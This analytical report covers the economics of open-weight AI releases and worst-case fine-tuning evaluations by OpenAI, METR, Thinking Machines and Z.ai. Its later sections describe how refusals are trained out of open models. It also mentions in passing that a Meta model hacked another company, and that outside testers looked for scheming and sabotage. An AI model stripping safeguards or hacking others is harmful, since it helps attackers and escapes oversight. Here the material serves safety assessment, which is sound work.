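Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers, under a non-commercial licence, but the weights leaked on March 3, 2023. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Meta first tried to have the copies taken down, then released Llama 2 for anyone to download on July 18. Even then, Zuckerberg hadn't ruled out making money from the models. Habibi quotes him as saying that year that he didn't expect much revenue from Llama soon, "but over the long term, hopefully that can be something".

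Meta's public commitment to releasing weights grew stronger for a while. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) says Meta was committed to publishing the weights of its frontier models for the foreseeable future, with some constraints. According to AI Frontiers, Meta also described open-source AI as a way to "control our own destiny". But in July 2025, Zuckerberg set out his plans for "personal superintelligence" and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to be more selective about what to release. Meta had also delayed Llama Behemoth, its largest open model.

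Meta released its first closed model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, without waiting until it led the market. The model led on some health and image tests but was weaker at coding, according to *Life After Llama*. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg promised to release open models in the same family later.

In August, Meta partly reversed course. It released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that it had distilled from Muse, under a standard open-source licence. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta also promised to release the weights of the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) notes that Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed product only five days earlier. Meta had a commercial case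 for opening it. According to Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*, Muse Spark trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Meta was offering it as a cheaper alternative.

Zuckerberg published an essay alongside Glimmer in which he called the concentration of power the biggest risk from AI. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. Meta still promised more open weights, though the incident may have made the company more careful about how it released them.

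Meta took more than nine weeks to release the promised weights. Muse Spark Open came out on October 15, with 816 billion weights and additional safety training. Lambert thinks it is almost certainly a modified Muse Spark 1.2, and ranks it behind two Chinese open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Three days before that release, Meta had launched the closed models Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which he ranks behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

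Meta now publishes models that trail the best free alternatives and keeps the Muse Wonder models closed. In September, it declined to say whether it would publish Muse Spark 1.3. Kitson reports that Wang said Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. That policy seems to conflict with Zuckerberg's recent remarks on a podcast, where he suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

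### Alibaba's closed flagship

Alibaba has published so many useful models that Qwen has become a standard starting point for other people's work. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Qwen, compared with 140,000 of Llama, according to AI Frontiers. Lambert wrote in February 2026 that researchers now used Qwen by default, as they had once used Llama.

Alibaba has been more restrictive with its largest models. It offered Qwen3-Max, a 2025 flagship, only as a hosted service. It published the large version of Qwen 3.8-Max, but under a licence that restricted commercial use. In mid-November 2026, it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba claimed the model's performance rivalled that of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

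If that claim is right, Habibi's theory predicts that a company will keep a model like Qwen4-Max closed. Customers who would otherwise pay an American company might pay Alibaba. Alibaba can keep publishing smaller Qwen models to attract developers and sell the flagship to those who need more.

### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

A model far ahead of the open alternatives would earn its owner the most as a closed product. It would also give criminals the most new ability if published. A company that cared only about money could therefore withhold the same model as one that cared only about safety. Habibi's result doesn't distinguish between these motives, because the lead he measured affects both revenue and risk.

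Companies' arguments about the rules should be read with the same caution. In Habibi's theory, a company with a large lead may gain by making open development less efficient, and he connects this with large companies' calls to regulate open releases. A trailing company has the opposite interest and can gain by warning about secrecy and concentration. These interests don't make either argument wrong, but outsiders need other evidence to judge how much safety influenced a decision.

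Test results are the most direct evidence that a company withheld a model for safety. A company that withholds a model because it is dangerous should be able to say which test worried it, even if it keeps the details private. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's own safety framework, and points to detailed results published with the weights. Those results are useful evidence about the model Meta released. Wang's explanation for withholding the most advanced models, as Kitson reports it, is a general policy and doesn't mention a failed test. Meta might be keeping a failed test private because admitting it could alarm customers and regulators, but then outsiders can't check the safety reason. They would need the same kind of evidence about Qwen4-Max before they could credit Alibaba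 with a safety decision.

A stated condition for release also helps, provided that it concerns danger. Others can test a condition such as "We will publish this model once it can't help an amateur attack a power station." The condition "most advanced technology" depends instead on what else Meta has built. Muse Wonder will stop being Meta's most advanced model when a better one comes out, but it will be just as capable of causing harm. Meta could still argue that hosting a model first lets it learn about the dangers and gives defenders time to prepare. If so, it should be able to say what it learned before it publishes the weights. Patience reports that Meta also announced an independent board structure for model releases. That would be better evidence of a safety motive if the board could overrule Meta's executives and published its reasons.

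Releasing weaker models is weak evidence that a company withholds its stronger ones for safety reasons. Meta publishes Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, and Alibaba has published many smaller Qwen models, so neither company has abandoned openness altogether. But a company protecting its revenue would also give away its weaker models, to attract developers and take customers from rivals. Stronger evidence would be a company publishing a potentially lucrative model because tests had found it safe, or withholding an obsolete one because tests had found it dangerous.

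Licence terms also give clues to a company's motives. A clause about monthly revenue might deter a cloud company but won't deter a criminal, so Meta's $20 million threshold and Alibaba's commercial restrictions on Qwen 3.8-Max look like attempts to protect income. Meta's licence also includes an acceptable-use policy, which at least addresses misuse.

Accepting some loss for the sake of safety also counts in a company's favour. Lambert estimates that the extra safety training lowered Muse Spark Open's score on a general index of AI performance by about one point. The loss is small, but Meta would have had little reason to accept it if it cared only about the model's ranking.

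On this evidence, Meta takes some care over the safety of what it publishes, but its choice of which models to publish closely follows its commercial interests. Alibaba plausibly acted for commercial reasons too, but the evidence is weaker, consisting mostly of its earlier licence and its cloud business. Both companies may also have had more than one reason. A better test will be possible once Muse Wonder and Qwen4-Max are out of date and no longer earn much. If either company then publishes its model without new safety evidence, revenue was probably the main reason for withholding it.

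### Companies that keep publishing

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, less than two weeks before Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. Both companies are Chinese, have government support and claim to be close to the frontier, so neither a strong model nor Chinese policy is enough to make a company stop. Alibaba has a large cloud business and an established name, while Moonshot still gains a lot from the attention that a leading open model brings. But even Moonshot tightened its licence with Kimi K3.

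Competition among developers that release weights also gives them less reason to stop. Lambert wrote in October that, without the new models from Meta and the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western ones. When so many good models are free, a developer gives up only a small lead by releasing another. Habibi estimates that a model two points ahead of the best open alternative would be only about two percentage points less likely to have public weights than one level with it.

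These releases don't show that the publishers found their models safe. AISI judged Kimi K3.1 Pro about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5. A company could publish such a model after careful tests, or because it cared more about winning customers. Companies need the same evidence to justify publishing a model as they do to justify withholding it.

Companies lose little by publishing weights partly because other companies publish theirs. If Moonshot and Z.ai followed Alibaba and kept their next flagships closed, the best free model would fall further behind the best closed ones. The next company with a strong model would then give up a larger lead by publishing it, and so would have more reason to keep it closed.

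## Whether sharing between developers can last

If a few companies stop publishing weights, how many others follow will depend on those others' reasons for publishing. Nvidia would gain from releasing Nemotron even if every other developer kept its weights private, because free models help it sell chips. A start-up that publishes to get noticed may gain more if its rivals stop.

Other sharing is reciprocal, which makes it much easier to break. A company gives away a model or a training method because it expects something comparable from its rivals, and it loses out if they take without giving.

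### A repeated game of sharing

Game theorists study reciprocity with repeated games. In the example below, which uses invented payoffs, two equal developers decide once per generation of models whether to share their work.

| Payoff to the company | Rival shares | Rival keeps its work secret |
|---|---|---|
| Company shares | 3 | 0 |
| Company keeps its work secret | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, each company gets a higher payoff from secrecy, whatever its rival does. Both therefore keep their work secret and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had shared.

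If the game continues, each company can threaten to stop sharing for good once the other takes without giving. Let w be the weight a company puts on the next generation compared with this one, so that at w = 0.5 a future payoff counts half as much as the same payoff now. The two options are then worth:

always sharing: 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − w)

taking once, then secrecy on both sides: 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w ÷ (1 − w)

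Sharing is at least as good as taking when w is at least (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5. If taking yields 9 instead of 5, w must be at least (9 − 3) ÷ (9 − 1) = 0.75.

Both figures would be easy to reach if a next round were certain. A company that discounts money at 10% a year and launches a new generation every six to nine months would then have a w of about 0.93 to 0.95. But w also has to include the chance that there is a next round. If there is a 40% chance that the rival will run out of money or stop releasing its weights for its own reasons before the next generation, w drops to roughly 0.56. Sharing then survives if the payoff from taking is 5, but not if it is 9.

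Real AI companies differ from the two in the example in ways that mostly make sharing harder. If one generation could put a company so far ahead that its rivals never caught up, they would have no way to punish it for not sharing. If both companies knew which generation would be the last, neither would share that one. They would then have no reason to share the one before it either, and so on back to the first.

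Companies also differ in how much they gain from sharing. A leader learns little from a follower's models and may have high sales to protect. If secrecy on both sides is worth 3 to the leader, sharing adds nothing, and no amount of patience will make it worthwhile. Retaliation is also imprecise, because a company that publishes weights gives them to everybody, including a rival that kept its own secret. The company can punish that rival only by withholding the weights of its next model, which also hurts the companies that did share.

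### Openness in a research race

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, analyse a race in which each team cares only about its distance from its best rival. A team that opens its model makes some extra progress through outside help and easier recruitment, but its rivals also make progress by building on the model. The payoff is:

payoff = own position − position of the best rival

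So a team should open its model only if that adds more to its own position than to its best rival's. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader is at 100 points, the second team at 90 and the third at 60, and that any team gains 4 points from outsiders by publishing. The leader would gain 1 point by learning from the third team's model, while the second team would gain 8 by learning from the leader's.

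| Team that publishes | Its own gain | Position of its best rival | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third team | 4 | Rises from 100 to 101 | 3 better off |
| Leader | 4 | Rises from 90 to 98 | 4 worse off |

Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that when every team is closed, those well behind the leaders have the most reason to open up. The third-place team doesn't mind helping the second, because it measures itself against the leader. Habibi similarly finds that companies with a larger lead publish less.

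The model does not show that reciprocity can sustain sharing, though. A team can use whatever others publish even if it publishes nothing, and the teams choose only once, so no team can reward others for sharing or punish them for withholding. Openness lasts only where publishing benefits a team regardless of what it gets back. A team that catches up may well stop publishing.

Predicting the outcome also gets harder as the number of teams grows, because one team's choice can change who another team's best rival is. Mladenovic and colleagues prove that deciding whether a stable set of choices with at least one open team exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case. Standard software can handle a few teams. If teams can open their models partly, for instance by publishing weights but not data, a stable set of choices always exists, but every team may stay closed in it.

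The paper also gives a condition under which stable choices produce the most total progress, but this condition doesn't seem to follow from the paper's own definitions. If publishing sets nobody back, total progress is highest when every team publishes, but the leader in the example would refuse to publish.

The model leaves out sales and safety and assumes each team knows exactly what everyone would gain. Mladenovic and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the gains, or public promises that commit a team, could change the results.

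### When openness helps customers leave

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* examines how a published model can help a rival win over the publisher's customers. In the November 2026 version, a developer sells access to a model, a business customer adapts it, and a competitor arrives one period later. Openness makes the model cheaper to adapt, so the customer uses it more and pays more in fees. But the customer can reuse some of the published tools and settings with the competitor's model, which makes it easier to leave. Its experience with the first model doesn't carry over, and this gives it a reason to stay. If both developers charge the same low fee in the second period, the customer stays when:

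strength of learning × use in the first period ≥ openness in the first period

The table applies the paper's formulas to the values from one of its illustrations, in which openness can be anything from 0 to 1.5.

| Strength of learning | Developer's most profitable strategy | First fee | First openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Earn what it can now and let the customer go | 2.5 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | Keep the customer by restricting openness | 2.5 | 0.33 |
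| 0.25 | Keep the customer with a low fee | 0.5 | 1.29 |

The developer is most open when it has given up on keeping the customer, which is not a very stable basis for a long-term policy. It becomes much less open once the customer is worth keeping, and more open again when a low fee can build enough loyalty.

In the final period of this model, both developers choose full openness, whereas a known last round destroys sharing in the repeated game. This is because openness here brings in fees immediately and helps competitors only later, so a developer with no later competition to fear has no reason to hold back. In the repeated game, the loss from sharing comes first and the reward depends on what the rival does next.

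A law could require full openness, but the developer would still set its own prices. In the last row of the table, the developer could not keep the customer under such a law, so it would raise its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The customer would put 39% less work into adapting the model in the first period and 9% more in the second. The paper calls this result an openness trap if society's early loss is greater than its later gain. The trap can disappear if customers can take their experience to another model. The analysis assumes that the competing models are about equally capable, so it applies better to ordinary business software than to a race at the frontier.

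### How the legal definition of "open source" changes releases

Governments can also make sharing more attractive by changing companies' payoffs. In the repeated game, a fine of 2 for taking without sharing would cut the taker's payoff from 5 to 3. Companies would then keep sharing no matter how little they cared about the future.

The EU's AI Act rewards openness indirectly by excusing open-source models from some paperwork, which in effect penalizes models that fall short of the definition. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, model how a developer might respond. In their model, the regulator sets a threshold on a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open) and a penalty for models below it. The developer chooses how open to be, and a specialist firm then fine-tunes the model and shares the revenue. Greater openness makes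 fine-tuning cheaper, but the developer gives up fees and gets only a better reputation in return.

The developer meets the threshold if the penalty is larger than:

threshold × [initial performance + final performance × (developer's share of revenue − reputational gain − running cost)]

Suppose the two firms split the revenue equally and fine-tuning barely improves the model. With the paper's values of 0.15 for reputation and 0.01 for running costs, and a threshold of 0.5, the penalty must exceed 0.67 to persuade a developer to open a model with a performance of 1, and 3.35 for a model with a performance of 5. A fine that is large enough for the developer of a mediocre model may therefore be too small to persuade the developer of an excellent one.

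Qiu and colleagues find that for weak models, a well-chosen rule can leave both firms better off, because the specialist improves the model enough to increase the revenue they share. For strong models, a rule can at best move money from the developer to the specialist. If the definition of openness is too strict relative to the penalty, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty. If the definition is very strict and the penalty very high, the developer withdraws the model.

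So a definition that requires only public weights could keep more strong models open than one that also requires public training data. But the paper treats openness as generally good, considers only one developer, and leaves out the harm people could do with a published model. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would have to consider that harm.

### Splitting the bill for a shared model

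Training costs may lead individual companies to stop releasing open models even as demand for them grows. In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, Lambert argues that the companies that depend on these models will eventually have to form a consortium to pay for them. He thinks many would agree to pay a tenth of the cost of a leading model, or a fiftieth if the consortium worked well. For a $2 billion model, that would be $200 million or $40 million each. Members could influence decisions such as model size, and might get early access to build tools before the release.

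A company that pays nothing can still download the finished weights, so a member's $40 million buys only some influence and early access. If 10 of the 50 members decide this isn't worth the money and leave, the other 40 have to pay $50 million each, and more of them may leave. Longer early access would give members more reason to stay, but it would also make the model less open.

Lambert admits his instinct is to predict that a consortium will fail, because training a model takes intense focus and it would have to serve many different users. According to Interconnects, sharing information lowers the cost of later models, but each of the best developers is constantly adapting its own hardware, data and infrastructure to work together. Companies don't already build on one shared model because it wouldn't fit any of these developers perfectly.

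Lambert still thinks economic pressure will make a consortium inevitable. That seems too strong, because companies can also rent closed models or use free Chinese ones for as long as their developers keep releasing them. He considered the finances of Moonshot and Z.ai precarious, but both were still publishing strong models in the autumn of 2026.

The closest thing to a consortium so far is the Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia (2026) announced in March with eight other companies. Mistral and Nvidia were to build the first model together on Nvidia's cloud, and that model would be the basis for the Nemotron 4 family. The other members would help with data, tests and expertise. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, promised performance requirements and test data from real use, and Sarvam was to contribute its work on language models for particular countries.

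Nvidia's announcement of the coalition doesn't mention a membership fee. Lambert describes the coalition as Nvidia's attempt to fund a consortium from inside one wealthy company. Members "may" contribute, and they continue to build their own models. A legal notice says that the announcement isn't a commitment and that Nvidia alone decides what to release and when.

This arrangement can survive the loss of a few members, but probably not the loss of Nvidia. Lambert gives three reasons why Nvidia might pull back. Nemotron could become too strong a competitor to Nvidia's biggest customers. Those customers could design their own chips, which would reduce the profits that pay for the models. Or the models could become so good that Nvidia would rather keep them, and the chips they run on, for itself. Nvidia is still expanding the programme. In December 2026 it announced more open models for fields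 including finance, robotics and healthcare.

### Sharing security tools

In July 2026 Nvidia also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, with more than 100 partners. According to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the alliance aims to give people who defend computer systems open tools they can inspect and run themselves. Each partner pays for what it contributes, and the founding statement sets no minimum contribution.

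Most of the contributions are software. Microsoft lists a system in which several AI agents look for bugs and try to prove that attackers could exploit them. Hugging Face lists a file format that stores weights without letting hidden code run. Nvidia is contributing models, weights and data as well as software, and SpaceXAI says it plans to publish the weights of its Grok models.

Companies can sustain this kind of sharing more easily than the sharing of frontier weights. Every user of a security tool benefits when someone else fixes a fault in it, and few of the partners make their living selling that tool. Hugging Face had already given its file format to an outside foundation. But sharing such tools doesn't show that the alliance's members would publish a valuable model because others had.

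The alliance also asks governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and lobbying requires very little of its members. Signing the industry letter in favour of open weights that Nvidia and Microsoft led that month also required very little. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed it even though most of their models are closed. Anthropic didn't sign. Members could leave the alliance without losing much, and a serious attack using an open model might persuade some to do so.

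### Government support

Governments can pay for models that companies wouldn't fund on their own. In China, the state covers part of the cost through subsidies and its national AI fund, and the developers share their weights with the whole world. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that Beijing is using open models to spread Chinese technology across global markets, while Washington increasingly treats AI as a national security asset to be controlled. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so he isn't a neutral observer, but China's spending is consistent with his account.

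The Chinese government could end its support for open models if it decided that they were too useful to foreign rivals or too dangerous to release. Its support also doesn't oblige companies to publish everything. Alibaba, for example, receives subsidies but kept Qwen4-Max closed.

American public money has gone mainly to research. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million, about half of it from taxpayers, for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data and code along with its weights. The funding is enough for useful scientific models, but Lambert says rising costs have already begun to push non-profits out of training frontier models.

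Politics could also turn against open models. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which criticizes American fears of open-source AI, says that many policymakers now see openness as a cheap way for adversaries to catch up. If that view prevails, the US government may be reluctant to fund American open models that Chinese companies can download.

The design of a subsidy also matters. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* considers a government that helps customers pay for using a model. A small subsidy can benefit everyone involved. But a developer that had been charging a low fee to build loyalty may respond by making the model less open and raising the fee so much that customers pay more than before, even with the subsidy. A training grant that requires the developer to publish the weights would avoid this problem, though the developer could still close its next model when the grant ran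 out.

### Sharing without consent

Distillation lets a rival learn from a closed model without the developer's agreement. The rival pays at most for access to the model, whose original training the developer paid for.

Caixin Global's *The Real Flaw in China's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Anthropic and other closed developers urged policymakers to see Chinese open models as a national security matter, arguing that Chinese companies were catching up by distilling American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that on September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation.

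*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but the officials' defence doesn't address OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, which restrict customers from using their models to build competitors.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the Chinese have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists other ways to obtain an ability that a company has withheld, including theft, access through intermediaries and independent development. In the paper's simplest model, each route has a constant chance of succeeding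 each month, and these chances add up. Blocking distillation would double the average wait for a substitute if it made up half of the total, but would lengthen the wait by only 11% if it made up a tenth.

Distillation also weakens one argument for secrecy. In the research race above, the leader kept its model closed because publishing would have moved the second team forward by 8. If the second team could already get 5 of those 8 through distillation, publishing would add only 3, and the leader should publish because it would gain 4 from outsiders. A real leader also has sales to protect, so it is more likely to block suspicious accounts or limit access to its best models than to publish.

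If Chinese open models do rely heavily on distillation, then OpenAI and Anthropic are unwillingly funding part of the supply of free models. Restricting access to their own models would slow the development of new open ones, including those that American companies download and build on. It would also inconvenience honest customers, and a determined distiller could still buy access through someone else.

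## Testing what a model can do once its safeguards are removed

A company with good commercial reasons to publish a model still has to decide whether publishing it is safe. With a closed model, the company can test the product customers will use, with its refusals and filters in place. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train the refusals away, so the company has to assess the most dangerous version someone could make from it.

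A model with its safeguards removed can be very different from the one the company ships. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it asked the model for long written answers to questions about biological threats. The model refused and scored zero, so the score measured only its willingness to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply and to be better at biology, and the copy beat the human experts, who scored about 20%.

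Developers still often publish refusal rates. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the start-up's first open-weight model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures are useful to a business that wants to offer the model to customers, but they are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with it, so the report's separate evaluations of biological, chemical and cyber risks matter more here.

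Nobody has yet found a way to prevent people from training a model to stop refusing requests. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Stephen Casper and colleagues estimate that the best defences survive only several hundred steps of further training when independent researchers attack them. An attacker might need only a few minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even a defence that survived thousands of steps. Many people don't need to do the training themselves, because others have already posted thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled.

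Some developers therefore modify their own models as an attacker would before releasing them. In worst-case fine-tuning, a developer trains a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible in a given field and measures how dangerous it becomes.

### From a list of dangers to a decision

A developer first has to choose which harms to test for. OpenAI's internal rules, called the Preparedness Framework, cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI left self-improvement out of its gpt-oss study because the model was far from dangerous in that area and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

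The developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it will add safeguards or hold back the release. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for example, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A company should set its threshold before it sees the test results, because it may be tempted to raise it when a valuable model crosses it.

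The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Z.ai and the Chinese social enterprise Concordia AI, uses "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes. It argues that an open-weight model should count as crossing a line at a lower level of ability than a closed one, since the developer can't choose or monitor its users. Testing a copy with its refusals removed already accounts for part of this difference, but not for the number of people who can get the model.

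Next, the developer trains the worst-case copy and tests it. Outsiders should check the method, because a company that wants to publish a model has little incentive to keep trying to make it dangerous once the results suggest it is safe. The company's leaders then decide whether to publish the weights, withhold them, or do something in between, such as removing dangerous knowledge or giving access in stages.

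### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed published example in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with expert knowledge of machine learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

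The researchers imitated such an attacker by applying OpenAI's strongest internal training methods to the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They first trained it to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. They then made one version as good as possible at biology and another as good as possible at hacking.

OpenAI gave the biology version extra training in biology and web searching. It tested this version on four sets of questions, and SecureBio, a non-profit, helped test it on four more. For one of OpenAI's sets, scientists with PhDs wrote down laboratory procedures they had used themselves and that weren't available online, so the model couldn't have memorized the answers. Twelve experts answered the same questions for comparison.

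The researchers trained the hacking version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. They saved the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also used five small simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

The researchers compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals and also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows the results for the worst-case versions of gpt-oss.

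| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge in biology | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Working out why unpublished procedures failed | Worse | Clearly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek; the others not tested |
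| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not tested |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not tested |

The biology version improved mainly because it had stopped refusing and could use the web. Neither change helped much with hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused a hacking task in these tests, and web pages helped the trained version make progress only 4% of the time. The trained version failed mostly because of general mistakes, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Other methods of improving the model's performance added at most four percentage points.

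Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The company makes the final judgment through a wider process that also considers likely attackers and available safeguards.

The comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to other open models. The researchers got around the other models' refusals but gave them no extra training, so worst-case versions of those models would presumably have scored higher. The comparison also doesn't settle whether being about as dangerous as existing models is good enough.

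The comparison with o3 matters more because it connects the results to a threshold. If o3 is below High and the worst-case gpt-oss is generally weaker than o3, then gpt-oss should be below High too. This argument works only if OpenAI was right that o3 is below High.

### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to look for weaknesses in the study early enough to fix them. One reviewer, METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an account of its review in October 2025. OpenAI showed it an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of tests. The draft's results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, a different OpenAI model that the company had used to try out the method. METR's reviewers then questioned OpenAI's researchers in a meeting.

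METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. The recommendations went to the researchers and to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body. OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days.

Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. It was the only one of the four biology tests then in use on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so much of the case for placing o3 below High depended on this one test.

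OpenAI fixed a fault that had inflated ProtocolQA scores and retested all the models. It also added training material that was closer to the test, so that a poor score was less likely to reflect a lack of practice. The worst-case gpt-oss still scored below the experts. OpenAI made other changes METR had asked for, such as describing the attacker it had in mind and reporting separately the results of removing only the model's refusals.

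OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. They may differ over an urgent request for clear criteria for calling a model High, which METR considered only partly met. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but didn't reveal them or explain how it had chosen them.

This is the most serious gap in the study. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss is mostly weaker than o3, but they can't check how far either model is from the threshold. OpenAI was also more willing to change its training than to add tests. It carried out five of METR's seven recommendations for drawing out the model's abilities, but only two of the six for additional evaluations.

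METR didn't assess the model's abilities as a whole, whether OpenAI's thresholds were sensible, or whether the company should publish the weights. It also didn't consider groups with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For instance, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the retrained model, which somebody else could then misuse.

METR did the review under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft. METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

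### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines followed a similar process for two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three sets of internal tests. The first tested what the models knew about weapons of mass destruction and hacking, and whether they could put that knowledge into practice. The second covered a broad range of misuse, including cases where the models were using tools. In the third, staff paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in text, images and audio and across 17 languages.

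Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before its release:

- Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules on misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the model itself.

The testers found no ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allowed. The safeguards they tested weren't meaningfully weaker than those of other open models.

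Thinking Machines then trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran its weapons and hacking tests again. The altered versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add materially to the risk those models already posed.

This test covered a milder worst case than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes removing the models' refusals, but not training them to become better at biology or hacking. It gives no scores, so readers can't tell whether Inkling was well behind the most dangerous open models or almost level with them. It mentions giving the outside testers early access to Inkling, but not to the altered versions.

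Thinking Machines had less to prove because neither model was among the most capable available. It accepts that it will need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier. It hasn't yet decided what evidence should stop a release, but plans to publish more detailed rules.

### What Chinese developers have published

Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Only the documents for gpt-oss included tests of a deliberately altered model. There were none in the reports on Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, or on American models such as Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano. Some of these companies may have run tests without reporting them. The survey dates from October 2025, before the strongest Chinese models came out.

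Z.ai has since said more about safety in public. In August 2026 it delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai spent the two weeks on safety evaluations with vetted security partners. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay.

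Z.ai also published hacking scores for GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two models scored higher than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. These scores are for the model as Z.ai built it, but Z.ai trained it to find security flaws, so they may be closer to the worst case than a general-purpose model's scores would be.

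Three months later, Z.ai and Concordia AI wrote in their joint framework that worst-case fine-tuning tests are necessary before an open-weight release. Outsiders can now judge Z.ai's next release by that standard.

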